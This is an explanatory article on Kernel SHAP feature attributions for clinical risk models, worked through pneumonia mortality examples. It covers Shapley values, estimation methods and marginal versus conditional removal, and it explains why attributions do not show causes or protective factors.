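# Kernel SHAP in clinical risk models, and why its attributions do not identify causes or protective factors

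## Clinical risk models and the ideas needed to read them

Kernel SHAP (SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a single prediction of a statistical model into parts, one for each input. In medicine the prediction is usually a risk, such as a patient's chance of dying within 30 days given age, blood results and diagnoses. If that risk is above average, Kernel SHAP might attribute some of the excess to age and some to kidney function. Inputs that lowered the prediction get negative numbers. Clinical researchers use these numbers to rank the inputs of their models. Some also call inputs with negative numbers "protective", which in medicine normally means that something keeps people well, but the numbers alone cannot show this.

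### A small model for death from pneumonia

A risk model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's recorded data into a probability of an outcome. Each input is called a predictor, or a "feature" in machine learning. A single predictor rarely gives an adequate estimate, so most risk models are multivariable, meaning they combine several (Moons, Royston and colleagues, *Prognosis and prognostic research*, 2009).

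The classic clinical risk model is a logistic regression. *Risk stratification and survival time of patients with gram-negative bacillary pneumonia* contains an example for intensive care patients with three predictors: blood lactic acid level, intubation (a breathing tube in the windpipe) and acute kidney injury. The last two count as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

$$\text{log-odds of death in 30 days} = -3.999 + 0.421 \times \text{lactate} + 1.435 \times \text{intubation} + 1.564 \times \text{kidney injury}$$

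The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians add terms on this scale because log-odds, like a sum of terms, can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

For an intubated patient with a lactate reading of 2 and healthy kidneys, the formula gives log-odds of −3.999 + 0.842 + 1.435 = −1.722, which converts to a risk of 15%. If the same patient had a kidney injury, the log-odds would rise by 1.564 to −0.158, a risk of 46%. This 1.564 is the coefficient of kidney injury, the amount that one unit of the predictor adds to the log-odds. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which kidney injury multiplies the predicted odds of death, which is about 4.8 here.

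The same coefficient changes the risk by different amounts depending on the patient's other predictors. It raised the intubated patient's risk by 31 percentage points, but for a patient with the same lactate and no tube, it raises the risk by 13 points, from 4% to 17%. It therefore neither multiplies the risk by 4.8 nor adds a constant number of percentage points. Any statement about how much a predictor "adds", including a SHAP value, must specify the scale.

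The odds ratio also depends on which other predictors are in the model. Shirata, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction*, studied 872 pneumonia patients aged 65 or over at a Japanese hospital, 66 of whom died within 30 days. Considered alone, confusion on arrival was associated with 4.28 times the odds of death. When the model also included low blood oxygen, high urea, low albumin (a blood protein) and being bedridden, the ratio for confusion fell to 2.54. The ratio for being bedridden also fell, from 4.07 to 2.64. This is probably because these signs of serious illness tend to occur together, so the ratio for each one alone includes some of the risk associated with the others.

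The figure of 2.54 compares two patients who differ in confusion but match on the other four predictors. "Holding the other predictors fixed" refers only to this comparison within the formula, since nobody actually held any patient's albumin constant. Changing which other predictors are in the model changes the comparison, and usually the coefficient too.

### Models without a coefficient to read

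Many newer risk models are boosted trees or neural networks, and neither has a number like 1.564 to look up. A decision tree is a set of branching rules. One small tree might add 0.9 to the log-odds if lactate exceeds 4 and the patient has a kidney injury, 0.2 if lactate exceeds 4 and the kidneys are healthy, and nothing otherwise. The effect of a rise in lactate then depends on where it starts and on the patient's kidneys. A rise from 2 to 3 adds nothing, while a rise from 3.9 to 4.1 adds 0.9 for a patient with a kidney injury and 0.2 for a patient with healthy kidneys. A boosted model adds up hundreds of such trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function at each layer, so a weight near the input has no constant effect on the output.

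Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, draw the same contrast between logistic coefficients, which describe separate, straight-line contributions to the log-odds, and tree models, which also capture thresholds and interactions. (In an interaction, the effect of one predictor on the model's output depends on the value of another.) One way to address this difficulty is to explain individual predictions instead of summarizing the whole model. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a short forerunner of the main SHAP paper, is based on the observation that even a complicated model is easier to describe around one prediction for one case. Attribution methods take this approach by giving each predictor a number for one patient, which may differ for the next patient.

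### Who is at risk, and what would change the risk

Predicting which patients are likely to die is different from finding out what would make them less likely to die, which is a question about causation. A model can make the prediction very well without showing what would lower a patient's risk.

Moons and colleagues give the everyday example of the Apgar score, which midwives and doctors use to assess a baby in the first minutes after birth. One of its items is skin colour. Colour is a useful predictor because a blue baby is in danger, but the colour itself does no harm. It is a proxy for causes that are harder to measure, so putting pink powder on the baby's cheeks would improve the score without making the baby any healthier.

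An albumin level of 3.0 g/dL or below had the largest odds ratio in the Japanese model, 3.03, but Shirata and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether low albumin contributes to death or only marks a critical condition. Their regression cannot settle this, however accurate its predictions, but a trial that raises albumin in a randomly chosen half of the patients could, at least in principle. *Albumin administration in the acutely ill* describes such a trial, ALBIOS, in which 1,818 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock took part and 32% of each group died within 28 days. If an odds ratio of 3 measured the benefit of correcting albumin, a crude estimate is that about 14% of the treated group would have died.

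More recently, *Albumin Replacement Therapy in Septic Shock* (Sakr, Nierhaus and colleagues, 2026) reported 90-day mortality of 43.3% with albumin and 45.9% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial stopped early because too few patients enrolled, and nearly half of the control group received some albumin. Patients with septic shock also differ from older patients with pneumonia. A modest benefit remains possible, but the evidence for or against it has to come from studies of this kind, because the odds ratio would have been 3.03 whether or not albumin treatment helps.

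Predictors of low risk require the same care in interpretation. In *Risk factors associated with disease severity among children hospitalised with community-acquired pneumonia*, a study from Angola, children who had a cough before admission had about one-twentieth the odds of dying compared with those who did not, after adjustment for other predictors. This association does not mean that making a child cough would lower the child's risk of death.

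### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Researchers who want to answer the causal question often start by drawing their assumptions as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means they assume the first causes the second. *Causal evidence in health decision making* points out that a missing arrow means they assume there is no such effect.

A confounder is a common cause of a predictor and the outcome. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* uses the example of bookshelves, whose owners have less gum disease. In the diagram, arrows run from household wealth to both bookshelves and gum disease, but no arrow connects those two. Wealth alone can then produce the association, and giving people bookshelves would not reduce gum disease.

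A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Shirata and colleagues suggest that bedridden patients often swallow and cough less well, so they are more likely to breathe food or saliva into their lungs (aspiration) and develop a dangerous form of pneumonia. The diagram is a chain, with an arrow from being bedridden to aspiration and another from aspiration to death. If a model holds aspiration fixed, the coefficient for being bedridden excludes any harm that occurs through aspiration.

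A collider is a variable with two or more causes, so the arrows in a causal diagram point into it. Holding it fixed can make those causes look related when they are not. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives the example of kidney disease, which both smoking and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) can cause. Among women with kidney disease, those who never smoked must have developed it from another cause. Pre-eclampsia is one such cause, so it will be more common among them than among smokers. Within this group, smoking can therefore seem to prevent pre-eclampsia even if it has no effect on it.

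A variable's position in the diagram determines which of these it is, and *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* stresses that this position comes from clinical and biological knowledge, not from statistical behaviour. The data often cannot determine it. If wealth causes both shelves and healthy gums, the association between shelves and gums disappears among equally wealthy households. It would also disappear if shelves made people wealthy and wealth protected their gums. A risk model would be the same in either case, and so would anything computed from it.

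### The Shapley value

SHAP divides a prediction using a rule from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how they should share the result. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara share a taxi home along a single road. Alone, Ana would pay £6, Ben would pay £12 because he lives further out, and Cara would pay £18 because she lives at the end of the road. The shared ride costs £18, and they need to decide how much each should pay.

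One way to split a taxi fare among three passengers is to have them get in one at a time, each paying whatever their arrival adds to the fare. These amounts depend on the order, so each passenger's share is the average of what they would pay across all six orders.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | £6 | £6 | £6 |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | £6 | £0 | £12 |
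| Ben, Ana, Cara | £0 | £12 | £6 |
| Ben, Cara, Ana | £0 | £12 | £6 |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | £0 | £0 | £18 |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | £0 | £0 | £18 |
| **Average** | **£2** | **£5** | **£11** |

The averages are the Shapley values. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes them in just this way, as what a player can expect to add to a group that forms in random order. Game theorists call any group of players a coalition. If v(S) is the worth of coalition S and there are n players in the full set N, the share of player i is

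$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the amount player i adds by joining S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For Ben, this fraction is one third for the empty taxi, where he adds £12, and one sixth for the taxi carrying only Ana, where he adds £6. He adds nothing once Cara is aboard, so his share is £4 + £1 = £5.

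No other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are merged into one by adding their worths, each player's shares add up too.

Shapley originally used only three axioms, because his version of efficiency already required that a null player receive zero (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*).

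The axioms make this a defensible way to split a bill, but a person's share does not predict how much the fare would fall without them. Cara's share is £11, but the fare would drop by only £6 if she stayed at the party. Ben's share is £5, but the fare would not drop at all if he walked home.

### From shared costs to predictions

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied it to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Medicine was one of their motives, as they noted that doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even when the models performed better. In their version, the players are the patient's predictor values, and the amount to share is the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its expected prediction when none of those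 values are known.

They also showed why the calculation has to include every coalition. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. If only one input is hidden, the output is still 1, so a method that hides inputs one at a time assigns no importance to either. If both are hidden and every combination of inputs is equally likely, the chance of a 1 is three quarters. The two inputs together therefore account for the remaining quarter, which the Shapley value splits equally, giving each an eighth.

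In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a sum of contributions from its inputs, and that only the Shapley values give such a sum with certain desirable properties. They named the result SHAP and introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values for any model with a weighted linear regression.

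## How Kernel SHAP computes an attribution

Kernel SHAP uses only a risk model's inputs and outputs, so it works for a logistic regression, a neural network or a commercial score whose formula is secret. To explain one patient's prediction, it runs the model on many artificial records that combine some of the patient's values with those of other people. It then fits a small linear regression to the resulting predictions, and the coefficients of that regression are the attributions.

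### Coalition values

An analyst first chooses the patient and the background data, which are the patients whose values will replace those of removed predictors. The documentation of SHAP, the Python library for these methods, suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference patient or a summary made by clustering for larger ones. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background patients by default.

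The analyst also has to choose a scale. By default, the Python library explains the model's output, which for a risk model is usually a probability. A "logit" option gives attributions in log-odds, but the library still averages the probabilities before converting to log-odds, which gives a different result from averaging the log-odds directly. If two background patients have risks of 10% and 50%, their average risk is 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds, but the average of their two log-odds is −1.10.

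Next, the algorithm picks a coalition, a subset of predictors that it treats as known. Most models cannot accept a blank in place of a missing value, so the algorithm fills the removed predictors from the background data. It does this once for every background patient, runs the model each time and averages the predictions:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

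Here f is the model, x_S holds the patient's own values for the known predictors, and b^(k) holds the values of background patient k for the other predictors. Suppose the patient is 80, with asthma and raised urea, and there are only three background patients. To find the value of the coalition containing age alone, the algorithm changes each background patient's age to 80 and leaves their asthma status and urea as they were. If the model predicts risks of 11%, 15% and 22% for these three records, v(S) is their mean, 16%.

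This is marginal removal, which ignores any correlation between age and the values it fills in. Conditional removal would use values that are likely for an 80-year-old. When no predictor is known, v is the average prediction for the background patients, called the base value, and when all are known, v is the model's prediction for the patient.

### A worked example

Suppose the eight possible coalitions for this patient have the following values, on the probability scale.

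| Known predictors | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Age 80 (A) | 0.16 |
| Asthma (B) | 0.08 |
| Raised urea (C) | 0.14 |
| A and B | 0.12 |
| A and C | 0.24 |
| B and C | 0.11 |
| A, B and C | 0.17 |

The model predicts a risk of 17%, and the base value is 10%, so the attributions must sum to 7 percentage points. The Shapley formula divides these points as it divided the taxi fare, with predictors in place of passengers. The weights are again 1/3 when a predictor is added first, 1/3 when it is added last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can be added second.

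| Predictor | Added first (1/3) | Added second (1/6 each) | Added last (1/3) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 80 | +0.06 | +0.04 after asthma, +0.10 after urea | +0.06 | +0.063 |
| Asthma | −0.02 | −0.04 after age, −0.03 after urea | −0.07 | −0.042 |
| Raised urea | +0.04 | +0.08 after age, +0.03 after asthma | +0.05 | +0.048 |

The calculation for age is 0.06/3 + 0.04/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.06/3 = 0.0633. Before rounding, the three attributions add up to exactly 0.07.

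Adding asthma to a coalition lowers the average prediction by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the coalition. Asthma's attribution of −4.2 points is a weighted average of these changes. As with the taxi shares, the attribution differs from the effect of removing asthma alone, which would raise the average prediction by 7 points, from 17% to 24%.

### The same answer from a regression

The Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition. Kernel SHAP gets the same answer from a regression, which can also run on a sample of coalitions. Each coalition serves as one data point. Its outcome is v(S), and its inputs are indicators, one for each of the M predictors, equal to 1 if that predictor is known and 0 if it is removed. The regression looks for the additive formula

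$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(S)[v(S) − g(S)]². The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The "kernel" in the method's name is this weighting function. LIME, an earlier explanation method, also fitted a linear regression to altered inputs, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

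The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 20 predictors, a coalition with one known predictor has a weight of 0.05, about 49,000 times the weight of a coalition with ten. A single predictor's effect can be seen when it is the only one known or the only one missing, whereas a coalition of ten mixes the effects of many.

For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The regression must therefore fit these two points exactly, which means φ₀ equals the base value and the attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value. Some software approximates the infinite weights with very large numbers. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) call this approximation numerically unstable and impose the constraint directly.

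With three predictors, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression can be solved by hand. Subtracting the base value of 0.10 from every v(S) leaves 0.06 for the coalition of age alone, which the regression fits perfectly if age gets 0.06. It leaves 0.01 for the coalition of asthma and urea, which the regression fits perfectly if those two attributions add up to 0.01. All three attributions must add up to 0.07, so this also gives age a target of 0.06. The same reasoning gives asthma targets of −0.02 and −0.07, and urea targets of 0.04 and 0.05.

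Least squares would put each attribution halfway between its targets, at 0.06, −0.045 and 0.045. These add up to 0.06, which is 0.01 too little. Adding a third of the shortfall to each attribution corrects the total with the smallest increase in squared error. The results are 0.0633, −0.0417 and 0.0483, the same as from the Shapley formula.

To see why this works for any number of predictors, consider the difference between two attributions. Subtracting the Shapley formula for predictor j from the one for predictor i gives

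$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

Here N is the full set of predictors, and each term compares adding i with adding j to the same group T. For age and asthma, the difference is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 when no other predictor is known and 0.24 − 0.11 = 0.13 when urea is known. Each difference has a weight of one half, so the two attributions differ by 0.105.

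In the regression, the difference between the two predictors' coefficients depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them. The kernel gives comparisons between these coalitions the same weights as the formula above, so the regression and the Shapley formula agree on every difference between attributions. The constraint makes them agree on the total too, so they must agree on each attribution. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues credit the theorem to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

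### Linear models and other shortcuts

In a linear model, a predictor changes the output by the same amount whichever other predictors are known. Averaging over coalitions then makes no difference, and with marginal removal the attribution is simply

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where w_i is the coefficient, x_i the patient's value and x̄_i the background mean. The base value is the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee's paper prints the model's intercept here instead, which is correct if every predictor has a mean of zero.)

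The intensive care formula for pneumonia deaths is linear in the log-odds. Suppose that the background patients have an average lactate of 3, that half of them are intubated and that 30% have a kidney injury. The intubated patient from the earlier example, with a lactate of 2 and healthy kidneys, then has these attributions:

- Lactate: 0.421 × (2 − 3) = −0.421
- Intubation: 1.435 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.718
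- Kidney injury: 1.564 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.469

Adding the attributions to the base value of −1.549 gives the patient's predicted log-odds, −1.722. Lactate has a negative attribution, although its coefficient is positive, because the patient's lactate is below average. With a background of healthier patients whose average lactate was 1, the same patient's lactate attribution would be +0.421.

This shortcut applies only on the scale where the model is linear. A logistic regression is not linear in the probability, so attributions in percentage points need the full calculation. The library's logit option only approximates the shortcut's result, because it averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. To match it exactly, the analyst has to run Kernel SHAP on the model's log-odds.

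Kernel SHAP is also unnecessary for some more complicated models. The R package's manual, ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, describes a function that extracts exact SHAP values from additive models, which can include nonlinear effects but no interactions. TreeSHAP uses the branches of boosted trees to calculate exact values without sampling coalitions.

TreeSHAP's attributions can still differ from Kernel SHAP's. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, say this is mainly because TreeSHAP uses conditional removal and Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal. TreeSHAP also has a version with marginal removal, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues used to compute the correct attributions for their tests on tree models. Clinical researchers who switch from one algorithm to the other may therefore get different attributions from the same model, even when both calculations are correct.

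### When there are too many coalitions

A model with M predictors has 2^M coalitions, so 10 predictors give 1,024 and 20 give 1,048,576. With 20 predictors and 200 background patients, evaluating every coalition for one patient would take about 210 million predictions.

The Python library therefore evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default, or 2,088 for a model with 20 predictors. *RelShap* (2026) explains that the library includes every coalition of a given size if the total allows, and draws the rest at random with probabilities that follow the kernel. For 20 predictors, it includes all 420 coalitions with one, two, 18 or 19 known predictors and makes 1,668 random draws from the sizes in between. The randomly drawn coalitions need no further kernel weights because the kernel already determines how often they appear, and a coalition drawn twice counts twice.

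A model with ten or fewer predictors needs no sampling at this setting, because the budget exceeds the number of coalitions. The R package calculates exact values by default for up to eight predictors. Exact calculation is often practical for somewhat larger clinical models. With 15 predictors and 200 background patients, explaining one patient requires about 6.6 million predictions, which is feasible for a fast model.

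Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP in the Python library has by default selected ten top predictors and fitted the final regression to those alone, which can distort the results even with many samples. In a model with 30 predictors, at least 20 get an attribution of zero for each patient, even if their Shapley values are not zero. The remaining ten attributions must still add up to the prediction minus the base value, so they also include the other predictors' shares. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies Shapley methods to financial forecasts, warns that such selection can stabilize the regression but change how it divides the credit. An analyst who wants Shapley values for all predictors has to turn the selection off.

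### Sampling error

Two analysts who sample different coalitions will get somewhat different attributions for the same patient, model and background data. Kernel SHAP is a consistent estimator, meaning its estimates converge on the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions.

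Consistency does not guarantee that the estimates are correct on average at a given sample size. Covert and Lee (2021) studied this in *Improving KernelSHAP* by comparing the original method with a version they could prove was unbiased. The regression uses how often each pair of predictors appears together in a coalition and how a coalition's value varies with the predictors in it. The original method estimates both from the sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee's version calculates the pair frequencies exactly from the kernel and estimates only how the values vary.

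One experiment compared the original Kernel SHAP with an unbiased version that replaces an estimate with an exact quantity. Each method was used to explain the same prediction of a census income model 250 times, and the results were compared with the correct values. Nearly all of the error in both methods came from random variation between runs. The original method varied much less, and its bias was negligible. Across four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

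Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this theoretically in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. The main error of the original method depends on how far the coalition values depart from the best additive fit, while the error of the unbiased version depends on the values themselves. If the values were perfectly additive, the original regression would give the exact answer from any sufficiently varied sample, but the unbiased version's estimates would still vary between samples.

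Mayer and Wüthrich later showed that the original method is not strictly unbiased, because a random sample may contain too little variety for the regression to have a unique solution. The bias was negligible in their simulations too.

Covert and Lee's most useful change was paired sampling. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, in which the known and removed predictors swap places. If it draws age alone, for example, it also evaluates asthma and urea together. Without pairing, the original method needed 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy for a model of breast cancer subtypes, and almost 14 times as many for a credit model. The average over the four datasets was about nine times as many.

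They also proposed a rule for when to stop sampling. The algorithm estimates the standard deviation of each attribution and stops when the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. In the worked example the gap is 0.105, so the limit would be about 0.001. That is precise enough to show that asthma's attribution of −0.042 is below zero, but not for a predictor with an attribution of −0.0005, which could easily come out positive on the next run. If the sign of a small attribution matters, the analyst should calculate an interval for it or at least repeat the run with new coalitions.

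### More accuracy from the same number of coalitions

Researchers have since found ways to get more accurate attributions without evaluating more coalitions. For example, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which samples coalitions with high leverage more often. Leverage measures how much a regression depends on a particular data point.

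For this regression, sampling coalitions by leverage score makes every coalition size equally likely. With 20 predictors, each size from 1 to 19 gets 5.3% of the draws. Under the original kernel, coalitions with one known predictor would get 14.8% and those with ten would get 2.8%. Leverage SHAP adjusts the regression weights to correct for the different sampling, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

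In Musco and Witter's tests, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than the optimized Kernel SHAP in the Python library. Its fit is also guaranteed to be close to the best possible one if the number of coalitions grows slightly faster than the number of predictors. The guarantee is for the regression as a whole, so it does not directly limit the error in any one attribution.

A second approach is to fit a more flexible formula. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for pairs and larger groups of predictors. In the worked example, age and urea together raise the average prediction by 0.14, which is 0.04 more than the sum of their separate increases, 0.06 and 0.04. PolySHAP can represent this extra 0.04 with a separate term. To obtain Shapley values, it then divides each term equally among the predictors involved, so age and urea each get 0.02 from this term.

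Ordinary Kernel SHAP with paired sampling provably gives exactly the same attributions as PolySHAP with terms for all pairs of predictors. Paired sampling therefore accounts for two-way interactions without extra computation, and PolySHAP becomes more accurate than paired Kernel SHAP only when it includes terms for groups of three. With 79 predictors there are 79,079 such groups, far too many to fit from a few thousand coalitions.

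Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues then found a more general reason why pairing works. Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between each coalition and its complement. In the worked example, age alone has a value of 0.16 and asthma with urea has 0.11. Raising both by 0.05 would change two of the eight numbers in the table but none of the attributions. The part of v that is the same for a coalition and its complement is called the even component, and the rest is the odd component. Only the odd component affects the attributions, so effort spent estimating the even component is wasted.

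Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd component. It first fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important interactions, then runs a constrained regression with only those terms. They compared it with other methods on several models, using about 100 coalitions per predictor. The table below gives the mean squared error, in millionths, for three of these models.

| Method | Property values, 15 predictors | Breast cancer, 30 predictors | US health survey, 79 predictors |
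|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 28,000 | 22,000 | 47,000 |
| Averaging over random orders | 5,300 | 110 | 3,500 |
| Leverage SHAP | 340 | 32 | 620 |
| PolySHAP with groups of three | 0.32 | 40 | not available |
| OddSHAP | 0.51 | 4.2 | 58 |

PolySHAP reduced the error about a thousandfold for the property model but was slightly worse than Leverage SHAP for the breast cancer model, a language model and an image model, so adding groups of three does not reliably help at this sample size. OddSHAP improved on Leverage SHAP in every case. With 10,000 coalitions, its squared error was at least 6 times lower on all the models in the main comparison and 62 times lower for breast cancer, which makes the typical error for that model about eight times smaller.

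For the breast cancer model, a method with a fixed set of coalitions was more accurate than OddSHAP, with an error of 0.64 millionths compared with 4.2 millionths. The fixed-set method assumes there are no interactions among five or more predictors, and it did much worse on the language and image models. OddSHAP can overfit if it includes too many interactions.

The most recent methods use the results so far to choose which coalition to evaluate next. The method in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) picks the coalitions expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It reduced the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634 compared with an earlier adaptive method. With equal total computing time, it beat the best non-adaptive methods when each coalition took at least a tenth of a second to evaluate and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Many clinical models that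 use tabular patient data run much faster, so for these models it is usually simpler to evaluate more coalitions, or all of them.

### Errors that more computing cannot remove

All of these improvements bring the estimate closer to the exact Shapley values of a particular v, but they do not help decide whether that v is the right one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method. For instance, marginal and conditional removal generally give different attributions when predictors are correlated, even if Kernel SHAP evaluates every coalition.

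Attributions also vary with the choice of background patients. Even if a calculation is exact for one set of 200 background patients, another 200 from the same hospital would give slightly different coalition values. Covert and Lee's stopping rule does not detect this variation if the background stays the same throughout the run.

The model may also be wrong, or right for reasons unrelated to what protects patients. Kernel SHAP uses the model's predictions but doesn't check them against patients' outcomes. Even if a model were trained on randomly shuffled outcomes, the algorithm could still divide its worthless predictions exactly among the features. In the worked example, asthma's attribution of −0.042 has no sampling error because the calculation used all eight coalitions. It correctly describes asthma's contribution to this model's prediction, but asthma could have lowered the prediction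 because patients with asthma received faster or more intensive treatment.

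## What it means to remove a predictor

A fitted risk model needs a value for every input, so analysts have to define what it would predict without, say, a patient's age. They could train a separate model for every subset of predictors, but with ten predictors they would be explaining 1,024 models instead of the one in use. They could insert a fixed value such as the average, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the average of a yes-or-no predictor can be a value nobody has, such as half male and half female. Most analysts therefore average the model's predictions over many replacement values, usually chosen by marginal or conditional removal.

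### Marginal and conditional removal

Marginal removal, the default in Kernel SHAP, draws the replacement values from all the background patients, whatever is known about the patient:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional removal draws them only from values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

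x_S holds the patient's known values, X_S̄ stands for the values of the removed predictors, which vary, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given that". If only the patient's age of 80 is known, marginal removal uses the kidney function and diagnoses of all background patients, whatever their age, while conditional removal uses those of people who are about 80.

Both formulas give the same base value and final prediction, so their attributions add up to the same total. The split among predictors can differ, but not if the predictors are independent of one another.

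Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they suggested assuming that predictors are independent, which turns the conditional formula into the marginal one. Kernel SHAP's default calculation therefore differs from the original definition of SHAP whenever predictors are correlated, as they nearly always are in patient data.

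Conditional averages are hard to estimate because a dataset may contain too few similar people. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of someone 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height hardly anyone in a dataset will share. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) adapts Kernel SHAP to conditional removal in several ways. One gives more weight to background records that resemble the patient on the known predictors, and another assumes that the predictors follow a joint normal distribution. The weighting worked well when only a few predictors were known, and the normal assumption worked better when more were known. Other researchers train an additional neural network to predict the risk model's output from incomplete records. All of these estimates can be wrong, and they can't be checked against the true conditional averages, which are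 unknown for real data.

### A predictor the model never uses

Creatinine and urea are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose both are standardized, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and their correlation is 0.8. The model outputs the patient's creatinine and does not use urea. The patient has average creatinine (0) but high urea (2).

| Known predictors | v(S), marginal removal | v(S), conditional removal |
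|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 0 |
| Urea | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The two methods differ only when urea is known and creatinine is not. Marginal removal fills in creatinine from all background patients, whose average is 0. Conditional removal fills it in from patients with a urea of 2, whose average creatinine is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if the relationship is linear.

With two predictors, each attribution is the average of what the predictor adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Under marginal removal, adding either predictor changes nothing, so both attributions are 0. Under conditional removal, urea adds 1.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its attribution is +0.8. Creatinine adds nothing when it comes first and subtracts 1.6 when it comes second, so its attribution is −0.8. The patient's creatinine is exactly average, but it gets a negative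 attribution because it is lower than expected given the urea reading.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two standardized predictors. Let β₁ and β₂ be their coefficients and ρ their correlation. Marginal removal gives the attributions β₁x₁ and β₂x₂, and conditional removal moves an amount t from the second predictor to the first:

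$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + t, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - t, \qquad t = \frac{\rho\,(x_1\beta_2 - x_2\beta_1)}{2}$$

The transfer grows with the correlation, and credit moves in the opposite direction when t is negative. In the kidney example, t is −0.8 when creatinine is the first predictor.

This transfer can reverse a sign even when the model uses both predictors. Suppose a model of mortality gives disease severity a coefficient of 1 and treatment intensity a coefficient of −0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. For a patient one standard deviation above average on both, marginal removal gives severity +1 and treatment −0.2, while conditional removal gives severity +0.52 and treatment +0.28. Treatment's attribution becomes positive because intensive treatment is also a sign that the patient is very ill, even though treatment lowers the output when severity stays the same.

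### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the right choice rather than a crude approximation. They treat the model as a causal system whose inputs cause its output. To measure the effect of one input, an experimenter would set it to the patient's value and let the others vary as they normally do, which is how marginal removal works. Conditional removal mixes this effect with those of correlated inputs, so it can give a nonzero attribution to an input that has no effect, like urea above. They therefore object to attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

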